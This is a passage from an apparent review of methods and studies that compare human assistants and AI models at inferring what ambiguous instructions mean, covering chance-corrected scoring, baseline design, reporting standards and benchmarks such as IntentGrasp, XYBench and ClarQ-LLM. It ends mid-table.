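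So an AI that matched a patient's spouse might know nothing about the patient. Likewise, a model that has never seen the executive's mail could match her assistant on the board call, because most executives want that call to stay. To show that a model understands this executive, the experimenter should also score a simple rule that always picks the usual reading, and run the model with and without her history. The model's understanding of her is how much better it does than the rule when it has her history.

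Another paper on surrogates, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, shows that surrogates can score highly without knowing what an individual patient wants. It compared 200 patients' choices with their surrogates' predictions. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, the surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so somebody who always answered "yes" would have done better. The surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused it.

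A statistic called *kappa* corrects for this by measuring how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this scenario, 97.5% of the patients and 97.5% of the surrogates chose the drug. If the surrogates had answered at random in these proportions, they would have agreed with the patients 0.975² + 0.025² = 95.1% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.960 − 0.951)/(1 − 0.951), or about 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In the scenario about joining an adaptive clinical trial, kappa was −0.02.

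Surrogates can know something about their patients and still get a low kappa when nearly all the patients want the same thing, because the test gives them few chances to show that knowledge. A comparison with a long-serving assistant therefore needs enough instructions where the principal wants something different from what most people would want. Using only such instructions would exaggerate the assistant's advantage in daily work, so the experimenter should report results for usual and unusual wishes separately.

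### When familiarity adds confidence but not accuracy

In the experiment with married couples, speakers rated their confidence that their spouse had understood them at 6.27 out of 10, compared with 5.00 for strangers. Listeners were also more confident about their spouse (6.17 against 5.18). Neither speakers' nor listeners' confidence was associated with greater accuracy.

*I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found a weak link between confidence and accuracy. It analysed answers from 667 Swiss people aged 50 and over about what their partners would want at the end of life. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes "rather" or "very" well. They rated how important each of 11 things was to their partner on a four-point scale, and on average they matched the partner's own answer on 5.1 of them. Counting only whether the partner thought a thing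 important or unimportant raised the average to 8.6. People who said they knew their partner's wishes very well matched only about 0.7 more answers than those who said they knew them poorly or not at all.

A delegate's misplaced confidence can cancel the benefit of familiarity, because people who think they already know the answer don't ask. Savitsky and colleagues saw a related effect when students followed instructions to move objects on a grid. The students knew that the person giving the instructions could not see some of the objects and so could not mean them. When told to move "the mouse", for example, a student might see both a computer mouse and a toy mouse hidden from the other person. Students grabbed the hidden object in 24% of trials when a friend gave the instructions and in 15% when a stranger did.

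A new assistant who asks when the play starts may thus do better than one who has known the executive for ten years and sees no need to ask. A test that forbids questions removes this advantage. The principal may also be overconfident, and leave more out of a message to an assistant she expects to understand.

### The average person, the best person and a group

After choosing what kind of people to test, the experimenter can turn their answers into one human score in several ways. The average is what an executive could expect if she hired one of them at random. The best person's score shows what human skill can achieve, and is the usual standard in chess, where IBM's Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. A pooled score uses the answer that most of a group gave, so it measures a committee rather than the single assistant an executive would hire.

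Suppose each person reads 80% of two-way ambiguous instructions correctly, and their errors are independent. A majority of five people is then right whenever at least three of them are:

10(0.8³)(0.2²) + 5(0.8⁴)(0.2) + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

A model that scores 88% would beat the average person by 8 points and lose to the group by 6. In practice, people often misread an instruction for the same reason, so pooling their answers usually helps less than this. Pooling can even lower accuracy when an instruction misleads most readers. If each person has a 40% chance of reading it correctly, a majority of five gets it right only 32% of the time.

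The best person's score partly reflects luck. If 20 people who are all truly 80% accurate each answer 50 questions, the top scorer will typically get about 90%. To measure how good the best person is, an experimenter should identify that person on one set of instructions and score them on another. A company that tries 20 versions of a model and reports the best should do the same. If researchers run a model five times and take its most common answer, they should compare its score with that of a group of people.

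Older language tests mixed these methods under the label "human performance". *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examines SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks on which several systems had overtaken the human score. For six of the tasks, the human score was based on the majority answer of five online workers. For one task about word meanings, it was the average of four people's scores. In the first version of SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, one worker's answer counted as the human prediction and the other workers' answers as the key, so a person could lose marks for disagreeing with people who were wrong.

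### Conditions to equalise or report

Declerck and colleagues also found faults beyond the method of scoring. On most SuperGLUE tasks, systems took the full test while people answered only a sample, which for one task was 100 questions, or 3% of the total. The answer keys also contained errors. One passage explains that shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the key gives "true" as the answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. A careful reader loses a mark there, while a system trained on similar data may have learned to make the same kind of error. The researchers concluded that the evidence didn't establish whether systems or people performed better.

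Those systems are now obsolete, but a test of delegates can go wrong in the same ways. Background documents are the easiest condition to equalise, at least in principle. If the model receives the executive's calendar and a year of mail, the human should too. But a model can read thousands of messages in minutes and a person can't, so equal access doesn't ensure equal use. The experimenter could limit both to what a person can read in the time available, or let each use everything and accept that the result partly reflects the model's reading speed. Either choice is reasonable if the experimenter discloses it in the report.

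Examples of correctly interpreted instructions teach the delegate what the answer key rewards, so people and models should see the same ones. The Tomcat study, which compared the two directly, gave them unequal examples. People should also get a few unscored practice trials, because an experienced secretary who has never seen a test's simulated calendar could lose marks through unfamiliarity with the software. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts by its human participants and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

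A human delegate's tools may now include AI. If an online worker pastes the executive's message into a chatbot, the experiment compares two AIs instead of a person and an AI. In one set of its human tests, METR forbade AI tools, recorded participants' screens and removed the attempts in which people had used them anyway. In another set it allowed them and warned that this may have raised the human scores. Letting the human use AI may still be fair if assistants do so at work, but the experimenter should then describe the baseline as a person with AI.

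A fair time limit for the person is however long a good assistant would spend on such a message at work. Giving the person and the model equal time would make little sense, because a model can answer before a person has finished reading. The experimenter should also record how long participants took, because those given ten minutes may use only one if they earn more by finishing early.

Only the human delegates need to be paid and motivated. Workers on one SuperGLUE task earned $3.60 an hour, and Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may explain part of the systems' lead there. The highest rate on any task was $23.75 an hour. People still led the best systems on three of the six tasks that paid this rate, and on one of the four that paid less. This fits the suggestion but doesn't prove it, because the tasks differed in many other ways.

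The structure of the payment can matter as much as the amount. METR paid contractors for up to eight hours on a task, with bonuses for success and speed. It calculated that they succeeded half the time on tasks of about 1.5 hours, rather than the eight or so one might expect from the time they were allowed. METR considers this figure artificially low because the payment scheme made it worthwhile to guess quickly or give up and move on to another task. The figure therefore doesn't show that an AI that could manage two-hour tasks had overtaken skilled people.

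Both sides should be given the same permission to ask questions, in the same words. Stronger encouragement made Claude Sonnet 4 much better at knowing when to ask in the Ambig-SWE experiment, and people may be just as sensitive to the wording. A new assistant told that she "may" ask could hold back for fear of looking slow, but she might not if told that the executive welcomes questions.

### What researchers disclose

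If researchers can't equalise a condition, they can at least report it. A detailed list of what to report comes from a neighbouring field. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical and biological abilities, which they developed with advice from 23 experts. Where such a test includes a human baseline, STREAM asks evaluators to disclose:

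- how many people took part, their qualifications and how the evaluators recruited them;
- the human scores, with a measure of uncertainty, and any differences between the test the people took and the one the AI took;
- how much time people had, how much they typically used, what resources they could consult, and what gave them a reason to do well.

Under STREAM, evaluators who have no human baseline must explain why and offer another way to interpret the AI's score. STREAM covers only reporting, so a report could fully satisfy it and still describe a poor baseline. It would also need additions for a test of delegates, because a chemistry exam has no principal. The report should say how long each human delegate had known the principal, what they had worked on together, and whether the delegate could ask questions.

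Current practice falls well short of this. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 tests of models that answer questions about images. Forty-nine of them included human baselines, and only one of the 49 stated a time limit.

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in which people judged long texts written by AI. It checked each paper for 20 details that another team would need to repeat or interpret the study. The median paper reported seven, only five papers reported more than 13, and none reported all 20. Most papers gave the number of texts judged (85%) and the number of judges (77%), but only about half described the instructions the judges received, and 29% mentioned pay. The most common number of judges was three, and no paper used a statistical calculation to decide how many texts it needed.

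These figures overstate how much the papers report, because Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information on a point, however thin. Not every detail applies to every study, though, and they would expect a typical paper to report about 15 or 16 details. A researcher who doesn't mention pay may also have paid well. The review covers people who judge an AI's work, not people who do the same work as the AI, so it is most relevant to the claim that principals endorse the AI's results more often. Among papers that described their judges, 13% used their own authors, who may have wanted a particular result and were probably not the texts' intended readers.

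### Briefs written for people and briefs written for AI

People write instructions differently depending on who will read them, so giving both sides the same instruction may not be the fairest condition. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals who were early adopters of AI to write two briefs for a long project, one for a human colleague and one for an AI. The briefs for colleagues set out the purpose and broad goals, and left the colleague to decide how to reach them. The briefs for AI were longer and more rigid, with step-by-step instructions, selected background material and rules about when to stop and report.

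One participant's AI brief contained everything in the human version plus a long note telling the AI to check in at least once a day, get in touch whenever it was uncertain, and never make assumptions. The participants said they expected an AI to follow instructions literally and press ahead, whereas a colleague would infer what they meant. They also held things back from people for reasons unrelated to understanding. For example, one would not give a colleague 5,000 files, because human attention is scarce.

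The study shows what these professionals believed about AI, but not whether they were right, because nobody carried out the briefs. It also can't establish how common the habit is, since it had only 16 participants, all experienced with AI. But it identifies a problem for any test that takes its instructions from real messages. The executive wrote her eleven words about Leo's play for a human assistant who shares her office. If she had been writing to an AI, she might have added the start time, named the meetings that could move and told it to leave the board alone. If a test gives her original message to both sides, the AI lacks details she might have given it. If both sides instead receive the message she would have written for an AI, much of the ambiguity disappears, and the test measures how well they follow a detailed brief.

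One solution is to have each principal write both versions, and to give each version to both kinds of delegate. Suppose the results were as follows:

| Brief | Trained newcomer | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Written for a person | 80 | 70 |
| Written for an AI | 85 | 90 |

An experimenter who used only the human brief would report that the AI lost by 10 points, and one who used only the AI brief would report that it won by 5. All four scores together show that the person copes better when a brief leaves things out and the AI makes better use of detail.

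When each side gets the brief written for it, the AI scores 90 and the human scores 80. This may be the most useful comparison for an executive deciding whom to employ, but it doesn't test how well the two understand the same text. It also leaves out the executive's effort. If the AI's brief takes her 15 minutes longer to write, the experimenter should count those minutes as part of her effort, just like the minutes she spends answering a delegate's questions.

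## People and models compared when no questions are allowed

When neither side may ask questions, researchers can compare people and AI by giving both the same text and counting how often each picks the intended reading. They have used this method since 2022 to test the claim that AI picks correctly more often. Models did better in two of the earliest comparisons, and people did better in the larger recent ones. But nearly every result depends heavily on who the people were, what they had seen beforehand, or how the researchers chose the questions.

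### Early wins for models

In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) asked people and models to label sentences as X or Y. Each sentence in their test, AmbiBench, has two features that could decide the label. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions both an animal and an outdoor place. They picked one of the two features at random as the rule, and generated the sentences from templates to control how much the examples revealed about the rule.

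In one experiment, people and models saw two labelled sentences that fitted either of two rules, and then labelled a third. When an instruction named the rule, people were perfect on five of the six tasks, and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 did almost as well. In another experiment, no instruction named the rule. People and models labelled up to 20 sentences and saw the correct label after each one. The best model, text-davinci-002, clearly beat the people, who did about as well as curie, a smaller OpenAI model.

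The people in this comparison were complete beginners. Tamkin and colleagues hired them online for $12 to $13 an hour, showed them what the models saw with very little explanation, and recruited a new person for every sequence so that nobody could learn from an earlier one. The inputs were therefore equal, but a person given a barely explained list of sentences and letters must first work out what the task is. If the two features vary independently, each sentence after the first has an even chance of revealing which one matters, so after five sentences the rule is still uncertain only one time in 16. The people and all the models fell well short of an ideal learner that uses this evidence fully.

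Because the researchers drew the rule at random, knowing what people usually mean also helps little on AmbiBench. When the instruction didn't state the rule, people still got every answer right on the task where the rule was whether the sentence contained a negation. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation stands out to people. This would help a human assistant, because the person giving the instructions would probably notice the same things. In AmbiBench, the same tendency should mislead people whenever the rule is the other feature in the pair, whether the sentence contains a proper noun.

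In the other early study that favoured a model, real people supplied the intentions. Tambwekar, Dodeja and colleagues (2023), in *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language*, used the board game Risk. Players placed 14 troops on a map that already showed their opponents' troops. They then rated six goals, such as fighting as many battles as possible, from −100 to 100, chose up to eight constraints, and described their strategy in a paragraph. The answer key was the players' own ratings and constraints, which they gave before anyone tried to interpret their strategies.

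The researchers collected 1,053 of these descriptions from 230 players and used them to develop a small language model for the task. They then recruited 114 people to interpret descriptions. On average, the people identified 1.87 of the six goals, the trained model 2.76, and ChatGPT 2.10.

All three scores are low, partly because the descriptions are less precise than the answer key. The model sorts each rating into one of five ranges, so random guessing would get an average of 1.2 goals out of six right. If the human answers were scored in the same ranges, people were 0.67 goals above chance. A player who writes "hold Red at all costs" might have rated the battle goal at −10 or at −50, which fall in different ranges. The trained model had an advantage because it could learn from other players which ratings usually go with such phrases, which a newcomer can't know, however well they understand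 the strategy.

ChatGPT is a better stand-in for a general assistant than the trained model, because it was given only a prompt. On a sample of 30 descriptions, it identified an average of 0.23 more goals than people. Tambwekar and colleagues claim a significant advantage over people only for their trained model.

Another game gave the opposite result. *InterIntent* tested models in a social deduction game, where players try to work out each other's intentions. The models selected intentions for their own play with 88% accuracy, but trailed people by 20% when guessing the intentions of others. However, players in such games often have reasons to hide what they want, whereas a principal normally wants the delegate to understand.

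### Matching people with more examples

The Tomcat study, *Theory of Mind in Action* by Saad and colleagues, is closer to an assistant's work because the delegate has to act on what it infers. Its 20 scenarios take place in a small grid world where a simulated principal wants to reach a gem. The delegate, either a person or the AI agent Tomcat, watches the principal move, reads an instruction, and helps by fetching keys or unlocking doors. Eight of the instructions are clear, six leave out necessary information, and six are ambiguous.

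In one scenario, the principal walks left, stops beside a red door and says, "Can you get the red key?" The gem the principal seems to want is behind the red door, but a yellow door also blocks the way, so the correct response is to bring both keys. The study scores whether the delegate identified the goal and how good its actions and plan were.

Tomcat ran with two prompts. One contained seven worked examples with the reasoning written out, and the other explained the task and walked through two problems. With the seven examples, Tomcat running on GPT-4o did about as well as the 52 human participants, with no significant difference (p = 0.823). With the other prompt, which contained the same information the people had received, it did significantly worse than they did (p = 0.003).

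The extra examples could easily have affected the result. A delegate who has seen a solved case like the one with two keys knows that fetching things the principal didn't mention is scored as correct, while one who hasn't might sensibly bring the red key and wait for the next request. The researchers could measure how much the examples contributed by giving them to a new group of people. If those people improved as much as GPT-4o did, they would be ahead again, but if they didn't improve, the match between GPT-4o and people would be more convincing.

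The unequal comparison is useful to an employer who wants to know whether a carefully set-up GPT-4o can do the work of briefly instructed people. The employer can add seven examples to a prompt once and reuse them indefinitely, whereas every new temp would have to study them. But the result depends on the set-up as well as the model, and it doesn't establish that GPT-4o and people understand the same information equally well.

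A p-value of 0.823 wouldn't show that people and Tomcat perform equally well, even if the conditions had been the same. It means a difference at least as large as the one observed would be common if they were equal, but it would also be common if one were somewhat better. Over 20 scenarios, the measured success rate of a delegate whose true rate is 80% has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so the study could easily miss a moderate difference.

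Counting the clear instructions in the overall score makes a difference between delegates harder to see. Suppose two delegates handle all eight clear instructions correctly, but one gets nine of the 12 unclear ones right and the other gets six. They score 75% and 50% on the unclear instructions but 85% and 70% overall. Reporting the unclear instructions separately would show the full gap. Newer models have also replaced the three that Saad and colleagues tested (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3), so neither the match nor the loss is a guide to current systems.

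### How a hard set can push models below chance

*IntentGrasp* (Yin, Li and Carenini, 2026) reports the largest lead for people over models. On a set of 470 hard questions, all 20 models scored below 25%, while the researchers put human performance at about 81%. Seventeen of the models did worse than random guessing, which scores 15.2%. These scores probably make current AI look worse at understanding intentions than it is.

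The questions come from 49 datasets in which earlier researchers had labelled the intention behind a text. Yin and colleagues rewrote the labels as full statements and turned each item into a multiple-choice question with up to ten options. Many of the texts are requests an assistant might receive, such as questions about flights or bank accounts. Others are less like instructions. In one dataset, the task is to identify why a scientist cited a particular paper, and in others it is to identify the purpose of propaganda or abusive posts.

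No model reached 60% on the full test of 12,909 questions. To create the hard set, the researchers kept only questions that all the open-source models had answered incorrectly in their first run, and then balanced the subject areas. This filtering alone explains much of the open models' poor performance. They had already failed every question in the set once, so they could improve only by answering differently when they saw the options in another order.

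GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were not used to select these questions, but they scored only 11.7%, 16.6% and 21.5% on them. If the open models had done badly on these questions only by chance, the other three should have scored about as well on them as on the full test. They scored far lower, so the models must tend to fail on the same questions.

A capable model can score below chance on questions that similar models all got wrong. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with ten options each. On 900 of them, each model has a 70% chance of being right. On the other 100, one wrong option is so tempting that each model has only a 5% chance. If ten open models take the test and their errors are otherwise independent, all ten will be wrong on about 60 of the 100 tempting questions and almost none of the other 900. A new model of the same kind would score 63.5% on the full test but only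 5% on those 60 questions. Random guessing would score 10% on them, because it picks every option equally often.

Selection can therefore explain scores below chance if the models share their mistakes, but it doesn't explain why they prefer a wrong option. They may favour readings that people would reject, which would be a real weakness. Or the answer key may be wrong, and the option they prefer may be the better answer. If 5% of the full test had faulty keys, that would be about 645 questions, more than the entire hard set. Selecting the questions that every open model fails would concentrate these faults, because a model that read the text correctly would be marked wrong.

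The human figure doesn't help to separate these explanations, because Yin and colleagues estimated it without giving people the 470 questions. They used human scores reported with the original datasets and how often the datasets' annotators agreed. The estimate therefore covers the original tasks as a whole, without selection for difficulty. It is fairer to compare it with the models' scores on the full test, where people lead by at least 21 points instead of at least 56.

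Even that comparison is rough. Annotators share guidelines, so their agreement can overstate how well an untrained person would do. Treating kappa as a test score, however, would understate how well people do. If two labels are equally common and annotators agree 80% of the time, kappa is only 0.6.

Yin and colleagues also found that training on 262,759 similar questions raised models' scores by more than 30 points on the full test and more than 20 on the hard set. Models improved even in subject areas left out of the training. They may have become better at inferring intentions, or they may have learned how annotators tend to word and assign labels, which the annotators behind the human estimate already knew.

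Testing a few dozen people on the 470 questions could settle much of this. If they scored close to 80%, the models would have a serious weakness. If they scored near chance, as the models did, the problem would more likely be the answer key.

### When the user asks about the wrong thing

IntentGrasp offers a list of possible intentions, but a principal's message rarely comes with one. *XYBench* (Wiggers, 2026) describes a harder situation called an *XY problem*, in which a person wants to achieve X, mistakenly assumes that Y is the way to do it, and asks only about Y. For example, someone whose frosting keeps slipping off their cupcakes asks how to make it thicker, when the cause is that the cakes haven't cooled yet. The executive would have an XY problem if she asked for a faster taxi firm because she keeps reaching the theatre late, when the cause is a regular call that overruns.

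Ai2 and its partners collected 8,115 questions of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated 6,272 of them from WikiHow articles, and these have no human answers for comparison. The main comparison with people uses 1,557 real questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another. For example, a user may ask how to extract data from an XML file with a regular expression, a pattern for matching text. The pattern is likely to break on nested tags, so a good answer would recommend a tool designed to read XML.

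A language model breaks each answer into parts and checks whether the answer solves the request as stated, explains why that request doesn't suit the goal, and offers a solution for the goal. The test also measures which of the two solutions the answer centres on. According to the developer community PyTorchKR's summary of the paper *XYBench* (2026), five models included a solution for the underlying goal in 59% to 71% of their Stack Overflow answers, but centred only 35% to 41% of the answers on it. Of the top-scored human answers, 55% centred on that solution.

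A user who reads the whole answer will therefore usually find the better method, but one who copies the first piece of code may not. The people did better than the models in what they chose to emphasise, which doesn't mean that the models missed the goal in every remaining case.

The top-scored answer is also a poor stand-in for a typical human delegate, because readers voted for it from among the answers to each question, of which XYBench holds up to four. Suppose four people each independently centre their answer on the goal 18% of the time, and voters always prefer such an answer. The top answer will then centre on the goal in 1 − 0.82⁴, or about 55%, of cases. A model at 35% would score below the top answers but almost twice as high as the average person. If the top answers scored 55% but voters had ignored the goal when choosing them, the typical answer would also score about 55%, and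 people would be ahead of the model. To tell these cases apart, the researchers would need to report the scores of all the human answers, or of one chosen at random for each question.

The choice of questions favours people as well. The researchers looked for threads in which an answer or comment mentioned an "XY problem", so in many of them someone had already suspected that the user was asking about the wrong thing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then inferred the user's intended goal from the three highest-scored answers and the accepted answer. The top human answer and the models' answers were therefore judged against a goal inferred partly from that human answer.

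Stack Overflow's volunteers also had the advantage of being able to choose questions they knew about and ask the user for clarification in the comments before answering, while the models had to respond to every question immediately. But votes also come from later visitors, who may have searched for the stated request and just want it answered. This could help explain why barely more than half of the top answers centred on the goal, even in threads chosen for having one. Because the biases run in both directions, an executive can't infer from the 14-point gap between the top human answers and the best model whether a human assistant would notice her mistake more often than an AI would.

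### Recognising the goal and writing for it

The models looked much stronger when they only had to choose between two answers. They picked the one centred on the goal over the one centred on the stated request 71% to 84% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that models can recognise the better answer but do not write it themselves.

The gap is smaller than it appears, because a model that guesses will still pick the better answer half the time. If a model recognises the better answer in a share *k* of cases and guesses in the rest, its success rate is k + (1 − k)/2. A rate of 71% then corresponds to recognising the better answer in 42% of cases, and a rate of 84% to 68%. The 42% figure is barely above the 41% of answers that the best model centred on the goal. The researchers' filtering of the questions may also have raised the models' scores. They used GPT-5 to remove questions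 for which answering the stated request seemed good enough, so a language model had already favoured the goal-centred answer on the remaining questions.

Some gap between recognising and writing probably remains, at least for the models that chose best. In another experiment, the researchers added a line to each question asking the model to correct any misconception. The share of Stack Overflow answers that identified the mistake rose by 10 to 22 percentage points, but the answers' main focus hardly changed. A model can evidently point out that a regular expression is the wrong tool and still devote most of its answer to writing one.

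In an earlier study of non-literal remarks, Yerukola (2024) found that models wrote much more appropriate replies when the researchers told them the speaker's true intention. Asking the models to spell out the intention before replying helped much less. Those models seem to have struggled mainly because they failed to infer what the speaker meant. On XYBench, by contrast, models may partly be answering the question as asked out of habit, and people who prefer delegates to obey the literal words would not count that as a fault.

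In some fields, professional practice settles which answer is better. In *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Pu and colleagues study patients' questions that contain false assumptions. They say a safe reply typically corrects the assumption and then addresses the patient's situation, rather than answering the original question. A comparison of models and clinicians on such questions could be judged against this practice, which is a firmer standard than votes on a programming site.

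XYBench's answer key is less reliable. When people checked samples of its questions, all five recorded items were correct for 84% of 100 Stack Overflow questions and 68.5% of 400 WikiHow questions. A delegate that understood every user perfectly could therefore still lose marks, and the risk is greater on the artificial WikiHow questions that make up most of the test.

### Agents that follow bad advice

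A misguided request can do more harm when an AI agent acts on it. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a method developed at Google DeepMind, turns tasks from existing benchmarks into XY problems, in which the user makes a plausible but misleading suggestion. In tests of five models on six groups of benchmarks, scores fell by as much as 46.7% relative to the original tasks. With a drop that large, an agent that normally completed 60% of its tasks would complete about 32%. A general instruction to watch for XY problems recovered only part of the loss.

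These results are more recent than the models in IntentGrasp, and they suggest that misleading requests were still a problem in September 2026. But Wu and colleagues compare each agent only with its own performance without the bad suggestion, so the drop doesn't show whether people would resist better. A junior employee might also follow a confident suggestion from an executive, especially if disagreeing seemed risky. Experimenters could get a human baseline by giving skilled workers some tasks with the suggestion and others without it, then comparing their drop in performance with the agents'.

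## People and models compared when questions are allowed

When people and models may both ask questions, a comparison measures how well they draw out missing information as well as how well they infer what was meant. This lets it test the second of the four claims, that an AI gets more results right for the same effort from the principal. People scored higher than models in the three main comparisons, which date from 2024 to August 2026. But one tested only one person per language, another used only five products, and the third took its human scores from earlier experiments.

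### One student against the models

In one task from *ClarQ-LLM*, by Gan, Li and colleagues (2024), a customer orders garlic bread and a pizza from a menu that has several of each. The delegate must find out the type of bread, the type and size of the pizza and, for some pizzas, the sauce. GPT-4o plays the customer, using answers that a person wrote. The test has 260 tasks, nearly all with three to six missing details.

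The paper's summary gives success rates of 85% for people, 60.5% for Llama 3.1 and 50.8% for GPT-4o. The 85% comes from one student working in English, where GPT-4o scored 48.5%. GPT-4o's 50.8% is its score in Chinese, where a second student scored 80%. The students' leads are too large to be luck over a test of this length, but results from one person per language don't show how much people vary.

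The format in which the models received the conversation mattered even more. In English, Llama 3.1 scored 18% in what the researchers call chat mode and 60.5% in completion mode, while GPT-4o scored 13.5% in chat mode and 48.5% in completion mode. Llama's two scores are 42.5 points apart, while the student beat its better score by only about 24 points.

A delegate passes a task only if the customer states every missing detail, so a correct guess counts as a failure. This makes the test a good measure of how well delegates draw out missing details, but an executive would probably not object to a correct guess. People playing the customer often answered "Is there anything else I need to know?" by supplying what was missing, but the researchers barred GPT-4o from doing so when it played the customer. As a delegate in English, the older GPT-4 succeeded 30% of the time with the simulated customer,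 down from 38% with people. The simulated customer also approved the order without choosing a size if a delegate summed it up as "a 10-inch or 12-inch" pizza.

The students got more right than the models in this test, and they also took up less of the customer's attention. They asked almost exactly as many questions as the original human conversations contained answers, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 asked about half a question more per task in English. The English-speaking student's messages averaged 8.1 on the paper's measure of length, compared with 70.5 for GPT-4o's and 118 for Llama's.

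### Asking about words and asking about the task

People don't always ask more clarifying questions than models do. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) examined 100 conversations between pairs of people building block structures in the video game Minecraft. One player, the architect, can see the target structure but must rely on the builder, who can't see it, to build it.

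The conversations contain 16 phrases, such as "the red end", that could refer to more than one thing in the game world. The builders asked about none of them. When the researchers gave models the same conversations up to those points, Llama 3.3 70B generated a relevant question in five cases and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 did so in three.

The builders had a good reason not to ask, because a misplaced block takes seconds to fix. Under the rule for asking, it is often better to place the block and then say "like that?", and the builders frequently did. Sometimes they then had to redo the work, as when an architect asked for a block on each side of "the previous one" and the builder picked the wrong block. A model's response to the same instruction was a question about which block the architect meant. But nobody continued the conversations from the models' questions, so the study can't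 show whether asking would have saved time overall. An assistant who moves the supplier review and then asks "like that?" takes a bigger risk, because the supplier has already received the message.

When the builders did ask for clarification, they usually asked about the task: which colour to use, which way a row should run, or whether a pattern was about to repeat. The researchers conclude that models ask fewer questions of this kind. They base this on examples, because they counted relevant questions only for the 16 ambiguous phrases. In several of the examples, the model asked much the same question about colour or direction as the person had. The models did not tend to check finished work or interrupt to predict the next step.

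Different instructions may also explain part of the result. The prompt required the models to include a question whenever an instruction might be unclear, whereas the builders were just playing a game. Only one person judged which questions were relevant, and all the models are now old.

### A hidden task and a user who is still deciding

In both of these studies, the person giving instructions knows from the start what they want, but Dai and colleagues (July 2026) simulate a user who works it out during the conversation. They model the assistant's problem as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a mathematical description of someone who must act step by step without being able to see the true situation. It lists the possible situations (or *states*), the available actions, how actions change the state, what the decision-maker observes, and how good each outcome is. "Markov"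 means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

A decision-maker who can't see the state can still assign each possibility a probability and revise it after every observation:

new probability of a state ∝ old probability × probability of the observation in that state

In the Thursday example, the executive may want to move only the supplier review (50% likely), the board call as well (25%), or all three meetings (25%). The assistant asks whether to move the board call, and she replies, "I suppose so." If she would say this 80% of the time when she wants the call moved and 20% of the time when she doesn't, multiplying each plan's probability by the chance of that reply gives 0.10, 0.20 and 0.20. Dividing each by their total gives new probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%. The assistant now has to decide whether to ask again or act.

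The state in the test consists of the fixed true task, the user's changing idea of what they want, and the conversation so far. The assistant sees only the conversation. At each turn, it sends a message and either continues or commits.

One simulated user will eventually want a particular toy excavator truck. The vaguest version of the request is "I need something to keep him busy". A middle version asks for a fun toy that will hold his attention, and the most concrete describes a small child who loves construction vehicles and finds quiet toys boring. The simulated user gives short answers and doesn't volunteer details or invent preferences. After each exchange, another call to a language model, which is given the true product, rewrites the user's idea of what they want, moving it towards the truck only as far as the conversation justifies. A good question can therefore help the user work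 out what they want, as well as express it, much as the executive may not have considered whether she could arrive late until her assistant asks.

The researchers placed each true task among 14 similar ones. For shopping, these were the first 14 products in an Amazon search. For office work and coding, a language model wrote variants, such as a letter about a property purchase with a different buyer, price and deadline. Because the assistant ranks the 15 candidates in a separate thread, it can't use the list to choose its questions. The main measure of accuracy is how often the assistant ranks the true task first when it commits. Random guessing would put the true task first 6.7% of the time.

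### Separating the model results from the human study

According to the paper's abstract, models recovered the intended task 22% to 32% of the time, and people did so 48% of the time "in the same setting". However, the two results come from different conditions. The table gives the average accuracy of the 14 models for each kind of task and level of vagueness.

| Request | Shopping | Office work | Coding |
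|---|---|---|---|
| Vaguest | 22.0% | 27.6% | 32.2% |
| Middle | 24.3% | 38.7% | 41.5% |
| Most concrete | 27.9% | 88.0% | 78.1% |

The top row contains the figures given in the abstract. People did only shopping tasks, with the most concrete requests. Those requests made the office and coding tasks fairly easy for models but helped little with shopping, probably because the shopping requests describe the person who needs the product more than the product itself.

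For the human study, the researchers hired 50 people online at about $12 an hour. Each person had one conversation of up to 15 turns with the simulated user and then ranked the 15 products. Their accuracy was 48.0%, with a standard error of 7.1 points. On the same five products, the best model, GLM-5.1, scored 36.9%, with a standard error of 6.0 points, and the median model scored about 25%.

The gap between people and GLM-5.1 is 11.1 points. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is

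√(7.1² + 6.0²) ≈ 9.3 points

The gap is 1.2 times its standard error, with a 95% confidence interval from about −7 to +29 points, so the study doesn't establish that people beat every model. There is stronger evidence that they beat a typical model. Qwen3.5-9B, which was close to the median, scored 26.6%, and people led it by 21.4 points with a standard error of about 9.

These calculations treat the five products as fixed, although the results varied widely between them. People led GLM-5.1 by 42 points on wellington boots and trailed it by 33 on dog treats. Treating the products as a sample and weighting them equally gives people an average lead of 11.6 points, with a standard error of about 13.

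Dog treats account for much of the models' success. Most models found them at least 84% of the time but rarely or never found the antacid, boots or travel mug. Without dog treats, people would have scored 44% and GLM-5.1 about 19%.

The choice of products also affects which model comes first. On the full set of concrete shopping requests, Qwen3.5-35B led with 41.7%, and GLM-5.1 scored 28.8%. Qwen3.5-35B scored higher, 53.9%, on the vaguest requests. People never attempted those requests, so that score can't be compared with the human figure of 48%.

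The researchers also ran every model with its reasoning switched off or set as low as possible, so they compared people with models that did little or no reasoning before replying.

### Swapping the conversations

To find out why people did better, Dai and colleagues gave each model the human assistants' conversations and asked it to pick the product.

| Who talked to the user | Who picked the product | Correct |
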